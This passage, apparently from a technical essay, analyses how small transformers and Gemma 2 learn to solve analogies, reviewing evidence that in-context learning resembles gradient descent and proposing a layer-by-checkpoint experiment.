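Every counterpart is then offset from its source by the same vector, so the model only has to learn that one vector for f from the nine training analogies. This is a sketch, because it ignores the difference between input and output vectors and the model could store atomic facts in some other way. It would explain why random labels in the second category hurt performance, since the second equation would no longer hold.

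The sketch doesn't predict that the energy falls, since a shifted copy can be any distance from the original. In *Feature Resemblance*, there is a direct reason for training to bring entities together. In its example, a pika and a finch share the feature "feather", so the same question has the same answer for both, and training changes their vectors in a common direction. Counterparts in the synthetic task don't share answers in this way, since relation r12 leads from e1 to e2 but from e6 to e6's own partner in the second category.

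Minegishi and colleagues also tried a version without a functor token. The input lists three entities from the first category and the first two of their counterparts, for example "e1 e2 e3 e6 e7", and the answer is e8. The model still learned to solve held-out cases, though with more difficulty and lower final accuracy, so an explicit functor token isn't necessary. But the mapping is the same in every example, so the model could still store a fixed displacement elsewhere in its weights.

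### The three signatures

The researchers compute the energy from the entities' vectors in the embedding matrix, which change only as the model trains. PCA plots show no alignment between the categories at the start of training and clear alignment after 1,000 steps.

| Measure | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet energy | Falls | Mostly before performance improves |
| Attention from functor to source | Rises | Tends to come before the improvement |
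| Parallelism | Rises | Together with performance |

This order fits the proposed mechanism, but each measure could have other explanations. Any method whose answer depends on the source requires attention to the source, so that attention would have to rise even if the model memorised every analogy separately.

The energy covers all ten pairs of counterparts, and the model trains directly on nine of them. The energy could fall because the counterparts within those nine pairs move closer together, while the held-out pair stays where it was. Plotting the held-out pair separately, over many runs with a different pair held out each time, would show whether the alignment extends to analogies the model hasn't seen.

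The energy also depends on vector length. Minegishi and colleagues found that the embeddings can keep growing after accuracy has levelled off, which raises the energy slightly. If the vectors were already growing when the energy fell early in training, that fall is more convincing, because the counterparts must have moved together by more than enough to offset the growth.

Parallelism is the most direct evidence for a functor vector, and it rose for held-out analogies as well as trained ones. However, it can also be high for mismatched pairs. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where adding (3,0) maps every element exactly to its counterpart, the correct displacement from e3 to e7 scores 1, but the wrong displacement from e3 to e6, (3,−1), still scores 0.95. If the two categories are far apart, an f that merely points from one towards the other scores well on every pair. So the useful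 number is how much higher the correct pairs score than the mismatched ones.

The researchers also tested the functor direction with a bilinear probe, which scores whether two entities stand in a given relation:

$$\text{score}(e_i, e_j) = e_i^{\top} W e_j$$

The trained probe was 81.1% accurate. To see why it bears on the functor, add f to both entities, as the proposed mechanism does to reach their counterparts:

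$$(e_i+f)^{\top}W(e_j+f) = e_i^{\top}We_j + e_i^{\top}Wf + f^{\top}We_j + f^{\top}Wf$$

The counterparts should stand in the same relation, so the last three terms should add up to roughly zero. The simplest way to achieve this is for f to lie in W's null space, the set of directions that W maps to zero. The "null-space ratio", which is lower when W and f interact less, fell from 0.624 to 0.108 over training.

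This agrees with the addition account and is a different kind of evidence from parallelism. But 20 entities span at most 20 of the 128 dimensions, so the probe's training data constrain W in only a small part of the space. Comparing f with random directions would show whether f is special.

### When the ability fails to appear

Composition survives many changes that prevent analogy:

| Change from the default | Composition | Analogy |
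|---|---|---|
| 100 relation labels | Appears | Never appears |
| 1,000 relation labels | Appears | Appears, then fades |
| 90% of analogical facts held out | Little effect | Never appears |
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | Appears | Appears earlier |
| Weight decay of 1 | Appears | Never appears |
| Learning rate too high | Hard to learn | Unreliable |
| Many atomic facts removed | Little effect | Never appears |
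| Width of 64 | Worse than in wider models | Almost never appears |
| Width of 512 | Better than in narrower models | Harder to learn than at 128 or 256 |

The addition sketch fits two of these failures. With only 100 labels, the same label joins many different pairs, and one vector r can't match all of their displacements. Removing atomic facts makes the graph of relations sparse, so fewer equations tie the two categories together.

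This explanation fits less well with the failure when 90% of the analogies are held out. One analogy remains in training, which would be enough to determine f if the categories were already shifted copies of each other. Perhaps the atomic facts alone don't align the categories that closely, and the model needs several training analogies to finish aligning them. Or a single example may have too little influence in such a large training set.

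In earlier work on networks that generalise long after they memorise, weight decay usually helps by favouring solutions with smaller weights. In this transformer, a little weight decay speeds up the learning of analogy, but a lot prevents it, so Minegishi and colleagues conclude that smaller weights can't be the whole explanation.

### When the ability fades

With 1,000 labels, about 3.6 pairs of relations in each category would share a label, by the earlier calculation. The model learns the analogies but loses them as training continues. The correct answer's probability gradually falls, and the energy rises again. The researchers suggest that fitting the training data too closely disrupts the alignment.

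The return of the energy is some evidence that the ability depends on alignment, since the two appear and disappear together. But the energy would also rise if the vectors grew longer. Parallelism ignores length, so a fall in parallelism would be better evidence that the arrangement broke down. The researchers track parallelism for this run too, but discuss only the energy.

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in another one-layer transformer, which learned comparisons among 10 to 20 ordered entities. The model fit its training comparisons almost immediately. Accuracy on new comparisons rose later, along with the share of the embeddings' variance that lay along a single line, and then both declined. This model was trained with weight decay and the analogy model without it, so the decline can happen either way.

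Several studies of in-context learning also describe models that generalise and then start to memorise. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) varied the number of different tasks in the training data. With few tasks, the model memorised at once. With a moderate number, it generalised for a while and then got worse, and with many it often kept generalising. The results for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 relation labels follow the same pattern, although adding labels for one pair of categories isn't the same as adding tasks.

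This work has produced two explanations. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a trade-off between low error and low complexity that shifts during training, so a more complex solution that fits the training tasks better can replace a simple general one. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), training moves the model toward the memorising solution from the start, and a rough approximation of that solution happens to resemble the general one.

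The second explanation could still fit the analogy model, even though that model solves analogies only after it has fitted the training facts. A model that gets every training answer right can still be far from its lowest loss, because it can keep raising the probabilities of those answers. The training loss on the analogical facts alone would show how much the model still had to learn when the ability appeared and when it faded.

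### Where would deeper models align the categories?

Adding layers made the model worse at analogy under the default settings. Minegishi and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a four-layer model and found little of the alignment that the one-layer model had. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to fit the training data without aligning the categories.

But with other learning rates, deeper models also reached high accuracy on held-out analogies. So extra depth doesn't prevent a model from learning to solve analogies, and the failures may come from a learning rate that happened to suit the one-layer model. The plot of the four-layer model comes from the default settings, so it doesn't show what the embeddings look like when a deeper model succeeds.

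In a deeper model, the alignment need not be in the embedding matrix, so measuring only that matrix could miss it. The source entity is the first token of the input, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on which entity it is. The first few layers could turn unaligned embeddings into aligned hidden states, and a later attention head could copy the result to the functor's position.

Studies of related tasks have found alignment inside deeper networks:

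- *Feature Resemblance* proves that in a simplified network without nonlinearities, inputs with the same correct answer become more similar, or at least hardly less similar, from one layer to the next. Its experiments with GPT-2 show a similar trend.
- *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) looked at questions that combine two facts. At layer 5, the hidden states for one randomly chosen intermediate entity were scattered early in training. They later formed a cluster for familiar facts, and states from unfamiliar facts then began to join it.
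- *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) compared the hidden state for an entity and a relation with the hidden state for the entity they lead to. As the two became more similar during training, accuracy on new combinations rose in step.

*Feature Resemblance* also shows that the order of training can determine whether a deeper model aligns related entities. When GPT-2 was trained on all the facts together, related entities had an average cosine similarity of 0.995 at the final hidden layer, and the model answered every test question correctly. When it learned one half of the shared features last, the similarity was 0.43 and it answered only 0.7% correctly, although it fitted the training facts well in both cases.

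These results make alignment in later layers plausible, but all three tasks bring together inputs that stand for the same thing or share an answer. Analogical counterparts have different answers to the same question, so the last layers might have to separate them again. One could test this in a four-layer model that solves held-out analogies by comparing counterparts with mismatched pairs in the embeddings and after every layer.

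## How far does depth in a pretrained model correspond to training time?

The correspondence is loose. In the small transformer, counterparts move closer together and the correct answer becomes more likely as training goes on. In Gemma 2, the same two changes happen from layer to layer while the weights stay fixed. Minegishi and colleagues describe this as the same phenomenon along two axes, training time and depth. They suggest that Gemma 2 refines its representations with depth, and relate this to research that treats in-context learning as a form of gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error.

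Depth corresponds to training time in the limited sense that two pairs of curves have similar shapes. Two stronger claims would be more interesting if true, and they need different evidence. One is that each layer acts like a training step, so that a forward pass through Gemma 2 amounts to a short training run on the prompt. The other is that the abilities a model learned first are in its early layers.

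### What the two axes have in common

On both axes, many small additions accumulate. Each training step adds a small change to the weights, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Most other things differ:

| | Small transformer, over training | Gemma 2, over layers |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights | Hidden states |
| Vectors in the energy | Rows of the embedding matrix | Hidden states that depend on the prompt |
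| Where the relations come from | Training facts, which the model stores in its weights | The prompt |
| Correspondences given | Nine of ten | One of three in the main prompt |
| Number of layers | 1 | 26 or 42 |
| Information behind each change | A small batch of facts with their answers | The text so far, without the answer |
| Rule for each change | The same at every step | Different weights in every layer |
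| Probability of the answer | The model's actual output | A logit lens estimate until the last layer |
| Signatures reported | Energy, attention, parallelism | Energy |
| Timing | Energy falls before the answer improves | Together for the symbol prompt; energy first on E-KAR |

The most important difference is that training has an error signal, the model's error on known answers, which determines every change to the weights. No layer in Gemma 2 has access to the correct answer for e3, so a layer can only apply whatever procedure its weights already contain. If layers act like training steps, pretraining must have produced weights that implement a learning procedure using the facts in the prompt.

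### Gradient descent in a forward pass

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out how attention layers could carry out such a procedure. They used linear regression. Each prompt contains example inputs x_i with outputs y_i = W x_i, followed by a new input x_q. The matrix W differs from prompt to prompt, so the transformer has to infer it from the examples.

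An ordinary program could find W by gradient descent. With N examples and a learning rate η, one step on the mean squared error changes W by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

If W starts at zero, the prediction for the new input after one step is

$$\Delta W\,x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^{\top}x_q)\,y_i$$

An attention head can compute this sum. It compares the new input with each example input to get an attention weight, then adds up the weighted example outputs. The match is exact only for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax.

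The same layer also replaces each example's output with y_i − ΔW x_i, the part that the updated W still gets wrong. The next layer can then take another step in the same way. For example, suppose the true rule is y = 2x, the examples are x = 1 and x = 2, the new input is 3, and η is 0.2:

| After layer | What remains of the two outputs | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
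| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

The correct answer is 6, and each layer halves the remaining error. In this construction, each layer corresponds to one training step, so layer k gives the prediction of a linear model after k steps. But the linear model being trained is the small matrix W, which is not among the transformer's own weights.

Transformers can learn this solution through training. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on such prompts, and its weights matched the construction after a correction for scale. The layer performed the same as gradient descent even on inputs unlike those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that for one such layer and this kind of data, the optimal weights implement one step of gradient descent. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and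 colleagues showed that each layer in a stack of attention layers can perform one step.

The match is less simple in deeper trained models, which did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They behaved more like a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the example inputs at every layer. To match a five-layer model, the researchers tuned a separate learning rate and transformation strength for each layer, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. The match was worse with softmax attention and normalisation, which standard transformers use.

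*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) adds that such analyses depend on regression tasks and on tokens that already combine each input with its output. Some later work loosens these conditions, such as *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), which proposes a form of gradient descent for classification with softmax attention. None of this work shows that Gemma 2 runs gradient descent on an analogy.

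### What gradient descent could learn from the analogy prompt

Gradient descent learns from examples, and the main prompt has only one example of the correspondence, e1 with e6. Applying the linear construction to this example shows what gradient descent could contribute.

Suppose the input is the vector for e1 and the target is the vector for e6. If W starts at zero, every step adds a multiple of the same matrix, $h_{e6}h_{e1}^{\top}$. The prediction for e3 is then a multiple of the vector for e6, however many steps the model takes, so the model would incorrectly output 6.

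The result is better if W starts as the identity matrix, so that the first guess for an entity's counterpart is the entity itself. After any number of steps, W has the form

$$W = I + c\,(h_{e6}-h_{e1})\,h_{e1}^{\top}$$

where the number c depends on how many steps the model has taken. The prediction for e3 becomes

$$W h_{e3} = h_{e3} + c\,(h_{e1}^{\top}h_{e3})\,(h_{e6}-h_{e1})$$

When $c\,(h_{e1}^{\top}h_{e3})$ equals 1, this is the source plus the displacement from e1 to e6, the vector addition that Minegishi and colleagues propose. In-context gradient descent could therefore explain how a model applies a functor, but not how the categories become aligned, because the addition gives e7 only if the categories are already shifted copies of each other. The addition also doesn't change the vectors for e3 and e7, so the energy doesn't fall.

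Gradient descent on the energy itself would pull counterparts together. But a layer could only compute the gradient if it already had information about which entities are counterparts, and that is what the model has to work out from the prompt. Park and colleagues suggest that a model searches for a low-energy arrangement. Their suggestion avoids this problem because neighbours in their graph appear next to each other in the random walk. For the analogy prompt, the model would need to minimise a different quantity that it could compute from the relations a and b, and Minegishi and colleagues don't specify one.

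### Does a forward pass resemble fine-tuning?

Training the small transformer changes its weights. A closer parallel would therefore be the claim that examples in a prompt affect a language model in the same way as fine-tuning it on those examples. Damai Dai and colleagues made this claim in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023). Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and found little support for the claim.

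In the original comparison, researchers give the model a test question without examples and record each attention layer's output at the last token. They then measure how that output changes when they add examples to the prompt, and how it changes when they instead fine-tune the model on the same examples. The similarity score is the cosine between the two changes, averaged over layers.

The original study scaled each output to length 1 before subtracting, which inflates the score. Let z be the output for the question alone, and let r and r′ be two unrelated random changes at right angles to z and to each other, each with a squared length of 3‖z‖². The changed outputs, z + r and z + r′, then both have length 2‖z‖. After scaling, the two measured changes are

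$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r'-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

Both contain −z, so their cosine is 1/4 even though r and r′ are unrelated. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the average similarity in a 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also repeated the comparison on untrained models, which can't learn in context. For attention weights, they again compared changes, this time to the scores before the softmax:

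| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Attention, trained | Attention, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of the five datasets, so similarity on this measure is no evidence of a learned optimiser. The results for attention weights are mixed, with the trained model scoring clearly higher on three datasets. Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models do at least as well is therefore too strong for attention weights.

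Their other objection, which they call layer causality, applies directly to the layer axis. In a forward pass, what happens at layer 10 can depend only on the layers below it. In ordinary training, the error at the output passes back through the layers, so the change to layer 10's weights also depends on layers 11 and above, a dependence that a forward pass can't reproduce.

Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a version of gradient descent that works within this limit. They decoded a prediction after every layer, as the logit lens does, and updated each layer using only the error of its own prediction. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention. These scores are still low, and the researchers couldn't rule out irrelevant causes for the increase, such as the method's larger updates.

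Minegishi and colleagues cite the studies by Deutch and colleagues and by von Oswald and colleagues as evidence that in-context learning can have effects like those of gradient descent. Only the von Oswald study really supports this claim. Deutch and colleagues leave open a weaker resemblance, but their main results count against the claim that a language model's forward pass imitates its own training.

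Lingfeng Shen and colleagues object that the order of examples in a prompt affects a model's answer, whereas gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. Deutch and colleagues report this objection and reply that gradient descent on one example at a time would remove the conflict. But the steps would then follow the order of the prompt, and the layers would no longer correspond to them.

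### Steps along the prompt

A more recent theory also puts the steps along the prompt. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding context to a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block's output as changing the weights of its feed-forward part. Let A(x) be the attention output for token x alone, A(C,x) its output with context C, and W the first feed-forward matrix. Leaving out residual connections, the equivalent change is

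$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying W + ΔW by A(x) gives W A(C,x), which is exactly what the block computes when the context is present. The model never makes this change to its weights, so the formula describes a different computation with the same result.

When the context grows one token at a time, the equivalent weights change a little with each token, and Dherin and colleagues write these changes as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way with a suitably chosen loss. The result also holds for a randomly initialised network, so by itself it doesn't show that a model has learned to learn. But in a simplified linear case with suitable weights, reading the whole prompt is exactly equivalent to one step of ordinary gradient descent on the examples.

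These steps follow the prompt's tokens through one block, so they match Park and colleagues' growing random walks better than they match the layers of Gemma 2.

### Depth and training in one network

The theorem in *Feature Resemblance* about similarity growing from layer to layer covers both depth and training time in one simplified network. The network multiplies the input by a series of matrices, which all start as the identity. The inputs are orthogonal, and a few of them share the same correct label. Training updates one matrix at a time, from the first to the last. By the next-to-last layer, the representations of inputs with the same label have a cosine similarity above a fixed positive value that doesn't depend on the vectors' dimension.

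This happens because training adds a common component to inputs that share a label. As a rough sketch, suppose that all layers train together and that each one adds an amount c of this component, at right angles to inputs of length 1. After k layers, the similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{k^2c^2}{1+k^2c^2}$$

With c = 0.5, the value rises from 0.20 after one layer to 0.50 after two, 0.69 after three and 0.80 after four. If c grows in proportion to training time, doubling the training time has the same effect as doubling the depth. This is the clearest case for treating depth and training time as interchangeable.

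The theorem is weaker evidence that depth corresponds to training time, because it assumes the layers are trained one at a time, so deeper layers necessarily learn later. The researchers trained all the layers of their GPT-2 model at once, but they describe measuring similarity at the next-to-last layer, so it is unclear how they compared depths. The model also learned the facts during training rather than from a prompt.

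The same work found an effect of training order in GPT-2 and proves it for a one-block model. If half of the shared features come last, the representations of related entities stay almost at right angles and the model does no better than chance on the test. The effect was milder when pretrained models were fine-tuned. Llama succeeded 53% of the time when the shared features came last, 73% when it learned everything together, and 86% when the attribute it had to transfer came last. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 33%, 85% and 72%, in the same order.

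An experimenter can choose which facts a model is trained on first, but can't choose which facts its early layers process, because every layer works on the whole prompt. Within the pretrained model, the order of facts can vary only by their position in the prompt.

von Oswald and colleagues measured something closer to a transformer's development on both axes. They gave a two-layer model each input and output as separate tokens. The finished model matched one step of gradient descent, not two, because it apparently used the first layer to copy each input and its output into a single token. During training, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token before the model's performance jumped to that of gradient descent. So copying came first in both depth and time. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

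Olsson and colleagues found that language models form induction heads in a short period early in training, when their in-context learning also improves sharply. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) reproduced the abrupt change in training loss using synthetic data in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. Depth corresponds less closely to training time here, because the previous-token head acts in an earlier layer than the induction head, but the ability they produce together appears almost all at once.

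Some agreement between the order in depth and the order in training is unsurprising, even if layers don't resemble training steps in any other way. If a later layer needs the output of an earlier one, it can't become useful until the earlier one works, so the dependency produces the same order in both. Two stages that appear in the same order in depth and in training, although neither needs the other, would be more convincing evidence of a correspondence.

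### A layer-by-checkpoint experiment

Researchers could test the comparison by measuring one pretrained model at every layer and at many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The Pythia and OLMo model families are suitable because their developers have published checkpoints. The model has to solve the analogy prompt by the end of training, and the test should use many sets of digits.

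At each layer and checkpoint, the researchers would record:

- the energy ratio R between counterparts and mismatched pairs, after subtracting each category's average vector
- parallelism, as the cosine between the displacements of two pairs of counterparts
- the probability of the correct answer and of each wrong one, using a tuned lens fitted separately at every checkpoint, because the output step also changes during training

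The possible explanations predict different grids:

| Hypothesis | Across the layers of the final model | Across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and training time are interchangeable | R falls gradually, then parallelism and the answer's probability rise | Each change moves to earlier layers as training continues |
| Layers carry out a learned optimisation | The answer improves a little at each of many layers | The gradual improvement appears only after the model has learned the procedure |
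| A few layers look up the answer | The answer's probability jumps at particular layers | The jump appears at those layers and stays there |
| Late hidden states converge for other reasons | The raw energy falls but R doesn't | The raw energy falls even at checkpoints that fail the task |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers record the layer at which the answer's probability passes one half in a 40-layer model:

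| Training completed | If depth and time are interchangeable | If a few layers look up the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | Never |
| 50% | 20 | 17 |
| 100% | 10 | 17 |

A real model would probably give less tidy results, but a layer that keeps moving earlier is easy to distinguish from one that stays fixed.

The grid wouldn't settle whether layers act as training steps on the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues distinguish the slow learning that sets a transformer's weights from the fast learning inside a forward pass. Training teaches the small transformer one particular correspondence, while pretraining teaches Gemma 2 to handle many kinds of prompt. On their account, Gemma 2's layers could resemble the small transformer's training steps without following the order of Gemma 2's own pretraining.

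The wrong answers might be the most informative part of the grid. Induction heads form early in training, so early checkpoints may repeat the previous answer, 6, with later checkpoints switching to 7. The final model might show the same order across its layers, with 6 as the top prediction in the middle layers and 7 in later ones. A model doesn't have to predict 6 before it can work out 7 from the relations, so dependency alone couldn't explain a match between the two orders.
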